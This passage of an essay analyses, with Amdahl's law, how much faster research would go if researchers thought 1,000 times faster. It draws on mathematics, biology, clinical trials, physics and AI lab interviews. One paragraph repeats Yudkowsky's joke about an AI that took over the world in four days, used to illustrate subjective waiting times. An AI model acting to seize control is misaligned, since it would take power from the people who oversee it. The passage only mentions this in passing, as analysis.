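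The choice between faster minds and more minds matters much less when a project involves a lot of waiting. Effective labour shortens only the thinking, so it can replace $s$ in Amdahl's law. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and extra minds don't reduce the waiting. With a waiting share of 0.5, one mind at 900x makes the project 2.0x faster, and 900 minds at normal speed make it 1.9x faster. With a waiting share of 0.01, the speedups are 90x and 13x.

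## Which kinds of research depend most on waiting?

A waiting share of 0.01 may be realistic in pure mathematics, but cancer drug testing can't come close to it. The waits also have different causes. Some are natural, such as the day a human cell takes to divide. Others come from a shortage of equipment or money, such as the queue for a telescope, or from rules and institutions, such as the months a regulator spends reviewing a drug. A rich donor could shorten the queue and a government could shorten the review, but neither could do much to speed up cell division.

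The table lists some typical waits and how long each would last for a researcher running at 1,000x.

| Wait | Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000x | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software test | 10 minutes | 1 week | Equipment |
| An *E. coli* bacterium divides | 20 minutes | 2 weeks | Nature |
| A human cell divides | 1 day | 2.7 years | Nature |
| A computer checks a very long proof | 30 hours | 3.4 years | Equipment |
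| One round of a mouse experiment | 2–4 weeks | 38–77 years | Nature and money |
| The US regulator reviews a new drug | about 10 months | 830 years | Rules |
| A laboratory mouse lives out its life | 2–3 years | 2,000–3,000 years | Nature |
| A large final-stage drug trial | 1–4 years | 1,000–4,000 years | Nature and rules |
| The Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | 14 years | 14,000 years | Money and equipment |

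### Mathematics and philosophy

Mathematical results are sometimes delayed only because nobody has done enough thinking. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban developed techniques for proving that the theory is mathematically sound, but nobody completed such a proof until an AI model produced one in October 2026. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, one Balaban running at ten times normal speed might have done so too.

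AI systems now do mathematics fast enough to show roughly what happens when thinking speeds up and the rest of the field doesn't. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot.

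The model succeeded on 372 of about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of those successes.

Checking the manuscripts has taken much longer than producing them. Some came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, puts the share at about a third. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal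 check.

At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formally checked share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A computer check in Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they contain different proofs, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. For the Yang–Mills proof, five physicists took two weeks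 to satisfy themselves that the code matched the problem, and said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

Mathematicians have waited much longer than that. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check was finished only in November 2026. Formal checks are getting much faster, though. The AI company Anthropic needed 11 days in September to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer could check, and said in November that it could do this in 30 hours.

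The speed of checking largely determines how much a mathematician running at 1,000x would gain. A proof might take two years of thought and another year with referees. If the referees stay at normal speed, her result can be accepted at most three times as fast. If a 30-hour computer check replaces them, the thinking takes under 18 hours and the whole job about two days, around 370 times faster than the same job with a mathematician at normal speed. Sped-up colleagues could also referee her work, but mathematicians at normal speed would still need time to learn it before they could use it.

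Philosophers need even less equipment, but they have no equivalent of Lean, so they test arguments by trying to persuade each other. A group of philosophers running at 1,000x could hold a century of debate in about five weeks, but everyone else might need decades to read it and decide whether it had made progress.

### Software

Programmers also get answers quickly. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* (2025), Stephen Malina, an engineer at a biotechnology company, notes that a software engineer with a puzzling fault can start testing explanations within minutes. He uses the example to show how slow biology is by comparison.

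Even waits of a few minutes matter to a mind running 1,000 times faster. To that mind, a three-gigahertz processor would seem to run at three megahertz, slower than the original IBM PC of 1981. A programming job might need 160 hours of thinking and 100 ten-minute tests, each of which depends on the one before. The thinking would shrink to ten minutes but the tests would still take 17 hours, so the job would go only about ten times faster. A programmer can shorten the tests by buying a faster computer or splitting a large test among several machines. AI research involves much longer waits than ordinary programming because training a large machine-learning model can take weeks or months.

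### Cells and animals

Biologists and chemists often have to wait for living things to grow or for reactions to finish. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that this can take days or even weeks, "with no obvious way to speed it up".

Growing one cell into a million takes about twenty doublings. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty writes that *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in the best conditions and human cells in about a day. The bacteria therefore need less than seven hours to reach a million, while the human cells need about twenty days, or 55 subjective years for a researcher running at 1,000x. McCarty suggests switching to faster-growing organisms where possible. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes and could reach a million cells in just over three hours. Switching helps a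 researcher who only needs copies of some DNA, but not one who is studying human cells.

Growth is only part of the wait. Almost every experiment in molecular biology begins with copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells. McCarty says this takes up to a week because it has several steps, each lasting from a few hours to a day.

Work with mice is even slower. Malina puts the shortest affordable round of experiments at two to four weeks. If a biologist spends three weeks on each round and one week thinking about the results, she completes 13 rounds a year, and with instant thinking she would complete 17. Testing whether a drug makes mice live longer may take most of the animals' two- or three-year lives.

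Money also becomes a limit. McCarty reports that the price of making DNA fell from about $20 per base (one letter of the sequence) in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen further since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a gene of 3,000 bases, which costs about $300 at that price. If a protein designer running at 1,000x ordered one such gene per subjective day, the genes would cost about $300,000 per calendar day.

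Malina blames some of the slowness on habit. He writes that the companies biologists send work to can take days to quote a price, and that some still communicate by fax. Yet one company sequences small loops of DNA overnight for $15. A sped-up biologist might therefore wait less if she changed suppliers.

### Could biology still go ten times faster?

Amodei expects biology to speed up enormously despite all this waiting. He starts from the economic idea that adding more of one input helps less and less when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He names five things that can limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The same argument applies to a researcher's extra speed.

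He estimates that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the present rate. He reasons that over half of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so people could work on them at the same time.

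He doubts that biology could make a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them with changes before they get things right. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, if researchers run enough projects side by side.

With the same number of projects, Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold gain only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the time, and the figures for cells and mice make that unlikely. Amodei gets a tenfold gain by assuming far more projects and better choices about which to pursue. He imagines millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. One uploaded biologist would gain much less, and so would a team of them unless their funding grew with their speed.

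In an essay replying to Amodei, McCarty likes Amodei's goal but thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can reach it. He calls the speed of experiments probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because it limits how many ideas people can test. In his example, people have to run an experiment to answer even the easy-sounding question of whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene.

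McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A faster thinker might have suspected the gasket sooner, but she would still have needed someone to look at the dish and time to test each new possible cause.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists perform need abstract reasoning alone. These judgments are guesses, and they don't show how many hours each task takes. Still, the other eight tasks include handling tissue samples and operating microscopes, and an upload would need robots or people at normal speed for both.

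The disagreement is largely about why important discoveries came so late. Amodei points to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists later adapted for editing genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see how they could use it. He takes this as evidence that insight was missing, but data was missing too. Researchers did not report until 2005 that the system contains fragments of viral DNA, which they could recognize because others had by then sequenced enough viruses for comparison. A biologist running 1,000 times faster in 1990 could have read every paper on the subject and still not have had those sequences.

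The mathematics results of 2026 support half of Amodei's view, since AI greatly sped up research in a field that mostly requires thinking. They are weak evidence about biology. His estimate covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so nobody will be able to judge it properly for some time.

### Clinical trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and usually takes several months. Phase 2 can take up to two years. In phase 3, doctors compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, which usually takes one to four years. If researchers spend six months planning and analysing a three-year trial, thinking 1,000 times faster shortens the project from three and a half years to about three.

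Many of the delays occur because the drugs have small effects. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and doctors need a large trial to tell so small a benefit from chance. As a rule, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many patients. If a drug cured nearly everyone, a small trial could show that within months. Better ideas could therefore shorten trials by leading to better drugs.

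COVID vaccines show how far institutions can reduce the rest of the wait. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and the US regulator authorized the vaccine in December. This was far quicker than usual, partly because governments paid for large trials at once and the virus was spreading fast enough to give results within months. Amodei thinks roughly two months would have been enough. Even so, a designer working at 1,000x could have saved at most two of the roughly 340 days between the genome's publication and the authorization.

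Governments can't shorten the time a disease takes to develop. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so a trial of a drug to prevent it may have to follow healthy people for many years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts who will become ill.

### Colliders and telescopes

Peter Higgs and other physicists predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists at the Large Hadron Collider announced its discovery in 2012. A theorist running at 1,000x speed from 1964 would have waited 48,000 subjective years to learn whether the prediction was right.

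Most of that wait came from engineering, money and politics. European governments approved the collider in 1994, and it first circulated protons in 2008. The United States had started building a more powerful one, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. Faster engineers could have finished the designs sooner, but they would still have needed the tunnel, thousands of magnets and the money for them.

Physicists still have to wait after an accelerator is built, because the collisions that interest them are rare. To halve the random error in a measurement, they need about four times as many collisions. Amodei uses particle physics as his example of a field that lacks data. Physicists already have many theories and too few results to choose between them. He isn't sure that even superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

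Astronomers can shorten some waits by building more telescopes, but other waits depend on how fast events in the sky happen. In 2023 a North American collaboration called NANOGrav reported evidence of gravitational waves so long that a single one takes years to pass the Earth. The astronomers had timed signals from pulsars, which are spinning dead stars, for 15 years. More telescopes would have made each measurement more precise, but could not have made the waves pass faster.

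An astronomer running at 1,000x would have plenty to do at first, because public archives hold huge numbers of observations that nobody has studied closely. She could spend forty subjective years on them in about two weeks. But if the archives didn't go back far enough to show whether a star's brightness rises and falls every ten years, she would have to keep watching the star.

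## Can more thinking replace slow experiments?

An astronomer can't make a star change faster, but she may find another way to answer her question. Amdahl's law treats the list of experiments as fixed, but a researcher with centuries to think might find that some are unnecessary, which would reduce the share of the work spent waiting. This is the main reply to Kelly's objection that thinking is only part of science, and its best-known version is a short story.

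### The alien message

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, timed in a way that makes sense only from Earth. The flickers form a binary message. They stop after about seven weeks and four million bits, and people have ten years to study the message before the next part arrives.

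They work out that it is a picture made of a grid of cells, with 32 bits per cell. After years of work, they are left with two main theories. One treats the grid as a view of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by fixed rules. The second picture quickly rules out the automaton theory. After the third, physicists make major revisions to their proposed laws of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens. People trick the aliens into providing internet access, then build tiny machines in the aliens' world by getting one of them to mix some vials that arrive by post. All this takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

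Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

The people in the story are not only faster than the aliens but also smarter, and they have a whole civilization to work with. They run about 60 billion times faster, whereas an upload at 1,000,000x would need 500 calendar years to live through the same half a billion years. The story even supports Kelly on one point, because a planet of brilliant people thought for a decade without settling on one theory, and then settled the question with 128 bits of new data that took about two minutes to arrive.

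Yudkowsky makes the argument again, with Nate Soares, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin the page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* by conceding that a civilization that thinks 1,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology 1,000 times faster. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast would make the whole trip only 2.5 times faster.

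They then argue that people can often use thought in place of experiments, so the limit is weaker than it looks. Some of their suggestions would help an upload less, because they concern AI systems that are smarter than people as well as faster.

### Getting more from old data

General relativity is their best example. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Einstein began looking for a new theory of gravity in 1907 and finished it in November 1915. He spent most of those eight years thinking and learning mathematics, so at 1,000 times the speed he might have needed about three days. His theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, and British astronomers confirmed another of its predictions in May 1919 by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight during a solar eclipse.

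An Einstein running at 1,000x would have waited 3,500 subjective years for that eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait didn't hold up science, because careful physicists could already trust the theory from the Mercury data. In their view, scientists insist on new observations mainly to guard against hindsight, bias and cheating.

But an upload would need that protection more than Einstein did. If she tests 1,000 wrong theories against the same old data, and each has a 1% chance of fitting by luck, about ten will fit. With more time, she will find more of these. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story guard against this by showing bright students only the first 32 of a picture's 256 rows and seeing how well their theories predict the rest. An upload who has already studied all the data can't take the students' role, but a copy of her from before she saw it could.

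*Think Twice*, the reply to Kelly, gives other examples of how much people can get from very little information. In one experiment, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. They could do this only because they had seen Napoleon before and already had most of the information in their heads. *Think Twice* also points out that the Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight took place in 1783. This is good evidence that people overlook ideas for centuries, but weaker evidence that faster thinking would help, because the Greeks and Romans had plenty of time to think of the balloon and didn't.

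*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, shows where this approach stops working. Under Newton's law of gravity, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. A webcam can't detect that, and a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

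More video of the same kind wouldn't help much either. Once a viewer knows that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds very little to the first 2,000. In the essay, Titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and another of some grass, invites them to work out the laws of gravity from the pictures, and later reveals that both came from computer graphics programs that used neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

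Part of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. Titotal disputes the claim that the webcam would show which theory is true, but a reader replied that a good enough reasoner might think of general relativity simply because its equations are elegant. That seems possible, but having an idea is much less useful than knowing it is right. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) gives a simple example of the difference. If someone says she has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no listener, however intelligent, can work out the sex of the third.

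Yudkowsky accepts this limit, and says in the story that no one can learn anything about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. He and his critics disagree about how much useful information people have already collected but failed to notice, which probably varies a lot from field to field.

### Choosing better tests

A researcher who has learned all she can from existing data can still choose her next experiments more carefully. Suppose 1,000 equally likely explanations fit everything she knows, and exactly one is right. Each yes-or-no test takes a week.

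| Method | Calendar time | Subjective wait at 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| Test the explanations one by one | about 500 weeks on average | 9,600 years |
| Rule out half of them each week | 10 weeks | 190 years |
| Run ten planned tests side by side | 1 week | 19 years |

Halving takes ten weeks because 1,000 halved ten times is just under one. To run all ten tests in one week instead, she numbers the explanations from 0 to 999 and writes each number in binary, using ten digits. The first test shows whether the first digit of the right explanation's number is a 1, the second test shows whether the second digit is, and so on. The ten results give the number of the right explanation.

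A researcher using yes-or-no tests to find the right one of 1,000 explanations can't reliably do it with fewer than ten tests, no matter how long she thinks. Nine answers can form only 512 different patterns, so some explanations would share a pattern and she couldn't tell them apart. With a better instrument that gave ten possible results per test instead of two, three tests could be enough, because 10 × 10 × 10 is 1,000.

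Speed matters here because good tests are hard to design. Suppose the ten tests take a year to plan. A researcher at normal speed would finish sooner by starting to halve the possibilities right away, which would take ten weeks. A researcher at 1,000x could plan the tests in nine hours and have her answer about a week later.

The hard part is finding a test that will rule out half of the 1,000 possible explanations, and such a test may not exist. A chemist who suspects a leaking gasket can replace it, but that tests only one explanation. Biologists sometimes get around this by making thousands of different genetic changes to cells in one flask and marking each change with its own short piece of DNA. They can then read the DNA to see which cells survived. The If Anyone Builds It website recommends complicated experiments of this kind to fast thinkers, who can untangle the results quickly.

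If each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, she needs at least 19 tests instead of ten to identify the explanation with confidence. She can run them all in the same week if she has the money and equipment.

A worse problem is that the right explanation may not be on her list. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, and the explanations on her list predict 1,000 of them. If the real cause is something she never thought of and the answers are more or less random, they have a 98% chance of matching a wrong explanation. Ten more tests would reduce that chance to about 0.1%. She would then learn that her list is wrong, but she still wouldn't know what is missing from it.

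Yudkowsky and Soares compare this way of working with how engineers build space probes. Programmers can test software cheaply, so they try things and fix what breaks. A probe is too expensive for that, so engineers spend years getting it right, fit as many instruments as they can, and make them flexible enough to control from Earth if someone has a new idea later. A researcher at 1,000x would have good reason to plan even a one-week experiment this way, since she would wait 19 subjective years for the result, twice as long as New Horizons took to reach Pluto.

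Sometimes a sped-up researcher could skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is right. Engineers did this with an early GPS satellite, which had a correction for Einstein's theory that they could turn on or off. This is easy with two possibilities but would be much harder with 1,000. For example, a doctor can't give a patient 1,000 drugs in case one works.

### Simulating instead of testing

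If a researcher knows the rules a system follows, she may be able to run the experiment on a computer. Engineers design bridges this way, and AI systems have learned to control robots partly or entirely in simulation.

But the simulation runs on an ordinary computer, which doesn't speed up when she does. She could pause herself and lend the simulation the millions of GPUs that run her at 1,000x. This would help with calculations that divide easily among many chips, but much less with those that need a long series of steps.

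Simulating atoms requires a long series of tiny time steps. Chemists usually advance the simulation by about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, because atoms vibrate so quickly. At that rate, simulating one second of a protein's motion takes 500 trillion steps. Even if a computer finished each step in a microsecond, the simulation would take about 16 years. The real protein takes one second, so in this case the experiment is far faster than the simulation.

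Chemists can't avoid this by solving the equations exactly either. Quantum mechanics describes how the electrons in a material behave, but the calculation grows very quickly as the number of electrons rises. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing the combined state of those electrons using just ten points along each direction in space would take 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations. One of the more accurate ones takes about 10,000 times as long when the number of electrons rises tenfold, so a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons would take almost two years for 1,000.

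An upload with centuries to think might well find better approximations, but she would still have to check them against real materials. *Think Twice* concedes this to Kelly, but argues that researchers need to check each part of a model only once and can then reuse it at high speed. This works well for bridges, because steel behaves much the same in every bridge, but less well for living things, where a model that fits one kind of cell may fail on another.

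Proteins are a good test of how far calculation can go. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suggested that if an AI could work out proteins' shapes by thought alone, molecular machines would probably follow very soon. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 began predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. Its designers trained it on the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins, which biologists had spent decades measuring. Six years later, nobody has built the machines Yudkowsky had in mind, though he was imagining a superintelligence building them.

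There may be no shortcut to predicting what some systems will do. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram argues that many natural systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that any method of predicting the result takes about as much computation as the system itself goes through. Even an extremely intelligent mind would have to work through the steps. Wolfram also thinks that such systems contain some regularities that people can predict, and that this is why science works.

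Other systems are unpredictable because nobody can measure them precisely enough. In weather forecasting, small errors in today's measurements grow until they spoil the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measuring everything ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about a week, and thinking faster doesn't extend it.

Rough simulations can still save a lot of time if researchers use them to choose what to test. A chemist with 1,000 possible materials might use a quick calculation to discard 900 and a slower one to discard 90 more, then make the last ten in the laboratory. The calculations don't have to be very accurate, as long as they rarely rule out the best material.

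### Building smaller and faster equipment

A researcher could also speed up the experiments. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggested that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being very small or living in a virtual one. *Think Twice* applies the idea of being small to experiments. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a physicist could drop a diamond grain the size of a cell inside a tiny vacuum chamber. A weight takes 3.4 seconds to fall from the tower, while a grain takes 1.4 milliseconds to fall a hundredth of a millimetre.

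Some processes speed up even more when they are made smaller. The time a chemical needs to spread through still water grows with the square of the distance, so it spreads across a container a tenth as wide 100 times faster. Small experiments are also easier to run in large numbers. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemicals at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

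Shrinking an experiment can save time because the researcher may need fewer cells, even though the cells don't divide any faster. With a sensitive enough instrument, she might work with ten cells instead of a million. Growing ten human cells from one takes about three and a half days, while growing a million takes about 20. AI researchers save time in a similar way when they try an idea on a small model first.

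Yudkowsky gave a good reason in 2013 to think that today's equipment could be much faster. Nobody can speed up a scientist's brain, so companies have had little reason to build instruments that work much faster than scientists think. A machine that produces results overnight is fast enough for someone who goes home to sleep. If researchers ran at 1,000x, slow instruments would delay their work, and faster ones would be worth far more.

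Yudkowsky also gave the main objection to this, that new instruments take a long time to build because the first ones have to come from existing factories and laboratories at existing speeds. He joked that an AI which took over the world in four days might complain of waiting "twenty thousand subjective years" for the proteins it had ordered. Those numbers imply a speed-up factor of nearly two million. He thought a fast mind could wait a long time by its own clock without the delay seeming long to anyone outside.

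Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as evidence that people can work around slow steps. Its planners expected to spend 15 years and $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. But two years is a modest gain in time, and about 8% of the genome remained unfinished until 2022. Stronger evidence came later, when improved machines cut the time to sequence a person's genome to about a day. Engineers needed many years to develop those machines, and faster thinking would have shortened only part of that work.

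Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine more ambitious equipment, such as a bacterium that makes many drugs at once or takes instructions by radio. The radio signal would arrive almost instantly, but the bacterium would still need minutes to make a protein and longer to divide.

### How many rounds are left?

Suppose a biologist's project takes a year, with 28 weeks of thinking and eight three-week rounds of experiments, each depending on the last. If she thinks 1,000 times faster but follows the same plan, the thinking takes about five hours but the experiments still take 24 weeks, so she finishes the project about 2.2 times faster.

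She might instead do 100 times as much thinking, or 54 subjective years, which takes just under three weeks of calendar time at 1,000x. If this lets her replace the eight rounds with two better ones, the project takes about nine weeks, nearly six times faster. At 30x, the same thinking would take 93 weeks, longer than the original project. Going from 30x to 1,000x therefore gains almost nothing when the number of experiments is fixed, but it can gain a lot when extra thought reduces that number.

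The drop from eight rounds to two is a guess, and nobody has measured how many experiments a few decades of thought would save. If 54 years of thinking saved only one round, she would finish only a day or two sooner than with the original plan. The guess is most plausible when researchers already have good theories and plenty of data, as they do in much of physics and engineering. It is less plausible for a poorly understood disease, where the first experiment may rule out every explanation on the list.

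Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the number of experiments isn't fixed, but Kelly is also right that some have to happen, and faster thinking doesn't shorten them. If the biologist could do everything in one round, her project would take a little over three weeks, but if that round were a three-year drug trial, it would still take three years.

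## How much faster would AI research go if its researchers ran faster?

AI researchers need experiments too, but theirs are computer programs. A researcher who thinks she has found a better way to train a language model writes the code, trains a small model with it, and compares the result with a model trained the old way. If the new method does better, she tries it on a larger model. The only thing she has to wait for is the computer to finish, since her experiments don't depend on cells dividing or patients recovering.

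AI research is the best-studied case of sped-up research. The people who study it usually ask what would happen if AI systems, rather than uploads, took over the work of building better AI systems, but they often imagine those systems as human researchers who run faster and exist in more copies. They have better data than most fields offer. Economists can estimate how many people an AI company employs, what it pays them and how many chips it uses. Since 2022 they have also been able to track how programmers' output changed as AI tools improved.

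*Experiment compute* is the computing power a lab uses to test AI methods, as opposed to running the researchers themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing for the final training runs that produce its released models, and the rest for experiments.

A lab's compute limits how many trials it can run, and the length of each trial limits how soon a follow-up can start. Suppose a lab has 10,000 GPUs, and each trial takes 1,000 of them for three days. The lab can finish about 1,200 trials a year, however fast its researchers think. To a researcher running at 30 times human speed, each trial seems to last 90 days. If she needs 20 trials that each depend on the last, they take two calendar months. She could instead use all 10,000 GPUs for one trial at a time. If that made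 each trial ten times faster, her series would take six days, though the lab would still finish only about 1,200 trials a year. In practice she would gain less, because GPUs that train one model together spend time exchanging results.

### Five researchers' guesses

The closest thing to an estimate for sped-up people is in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that the company had 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as the original but no more skilled, giving it 900 times as much thinking as before. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

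Each researcher picked a past project that had taken at least a month, and most guessed how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how long the company would take to make the AI progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years, though some answered for other periods.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' worth in 2 (1.5x); 10 in 4–5 (2–2.5x); 30 in 10 (3x) |
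| 2 | 2–10x | 5 years' worth in 18 months (3.3x) |
| 3 | 8–11x, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 (20x) |
| 4 | 10x | 3 years' worth in 0.3 (10x); 10 in 3–4 (2.5–3.3x) |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 (3x); 10 in 1–2 (5–10x) |

Forethought summarizes the answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, though the first researcher's answer for three years of progress, 1.5 times, is below that range.

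If researchers thought so fast that their thinking took almost no time, Amdahl's law implies that the share of their current work time spent waiting is one divided by the overall speedup. A 1.5x speedup would mean that about two-thirds of that time is waiting, and a 20x speedup would mean that a twentieth is. Five people in the same industry therefore disagreed by more than a factor of ten about how much of their work was waiting.

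They also disagreed about whether the gain would last. By Researcher 4's estimates, the company would make three years' worth of progress in under four months, but the next seven years' worth would take about three years, roughly twice the normal pace. One reason for such a slowdown, according to one interviewee, is that the company would use up the readily available improvements and then need more computing power to find others. Researchers 1 and 5 instead expected larger gains over longer periods. Another interviewee thought a change of paradigm was probable within 3 to 10 years, and that the exploratory research needed for it would benefit a great deal from extra thinking.

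Most of the five interviewees said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so extra researchers would not produce an enormous speed-up. But they also thought that fast copies could get more out of the same chips, for example by watching every run and stopping it once it was clearly failing. The interviewers asked about four ways to get more out of the chips, and the answers varied widely.

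| Change | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No experiment has a bug | 5% faster | 5x |
| Better-designed experiments | 10–15% faster | 5x |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 5% faster | 10x |
| Better allocation of people and chips | 5% faster | 100x |

The researchers disagreed partly about what the questions meant. For example, a bug could be a typing mistake in the code, which a lab usually catches in a small trial before starting an expensive one. One researcher also counted as bugs experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question, and thought avoiding those would save a lot.

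The figures are hard to combine. Researcher 3's lowest estimates for the four changes multiply to 400x, but they expected overall progress to be only 20x faster. The gains presumably overlap, since a well-designed experiment is also less likely to contain a mistake.

Faster researchers would speed up small experiments the most, because researchers spend more time writing the code for them than waiting for the results. A team that codes 30 times faster could test many more ideas in small experiments, but some methods work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. This works with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that had tried it only on the smaller models might have discarded one of the most useful methods in the field.

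The sample was tiny, and the interviewers found it through their professional contacts. They thought it best represented researchers who expect AI to advance fairly quickly. One interviewee objected that no AI system would be just like a person except 30 times faster. This objection weakens the study as a forecast about AI, but the study is unusually relevant to uploads because they would be sped-up people. A bigger problem with applying it to uploads is that the scenario combines 30 copies with a 30-fold speed-up, so the answers don't show what either would achieve alone.

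### A company with one week to work

People find it hard to picture a lab that thinks 50 times faster than today's. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland suggest picturing a slower one instead. They describe three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing, measured in years of running time on an H100, a common AI chip.

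| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

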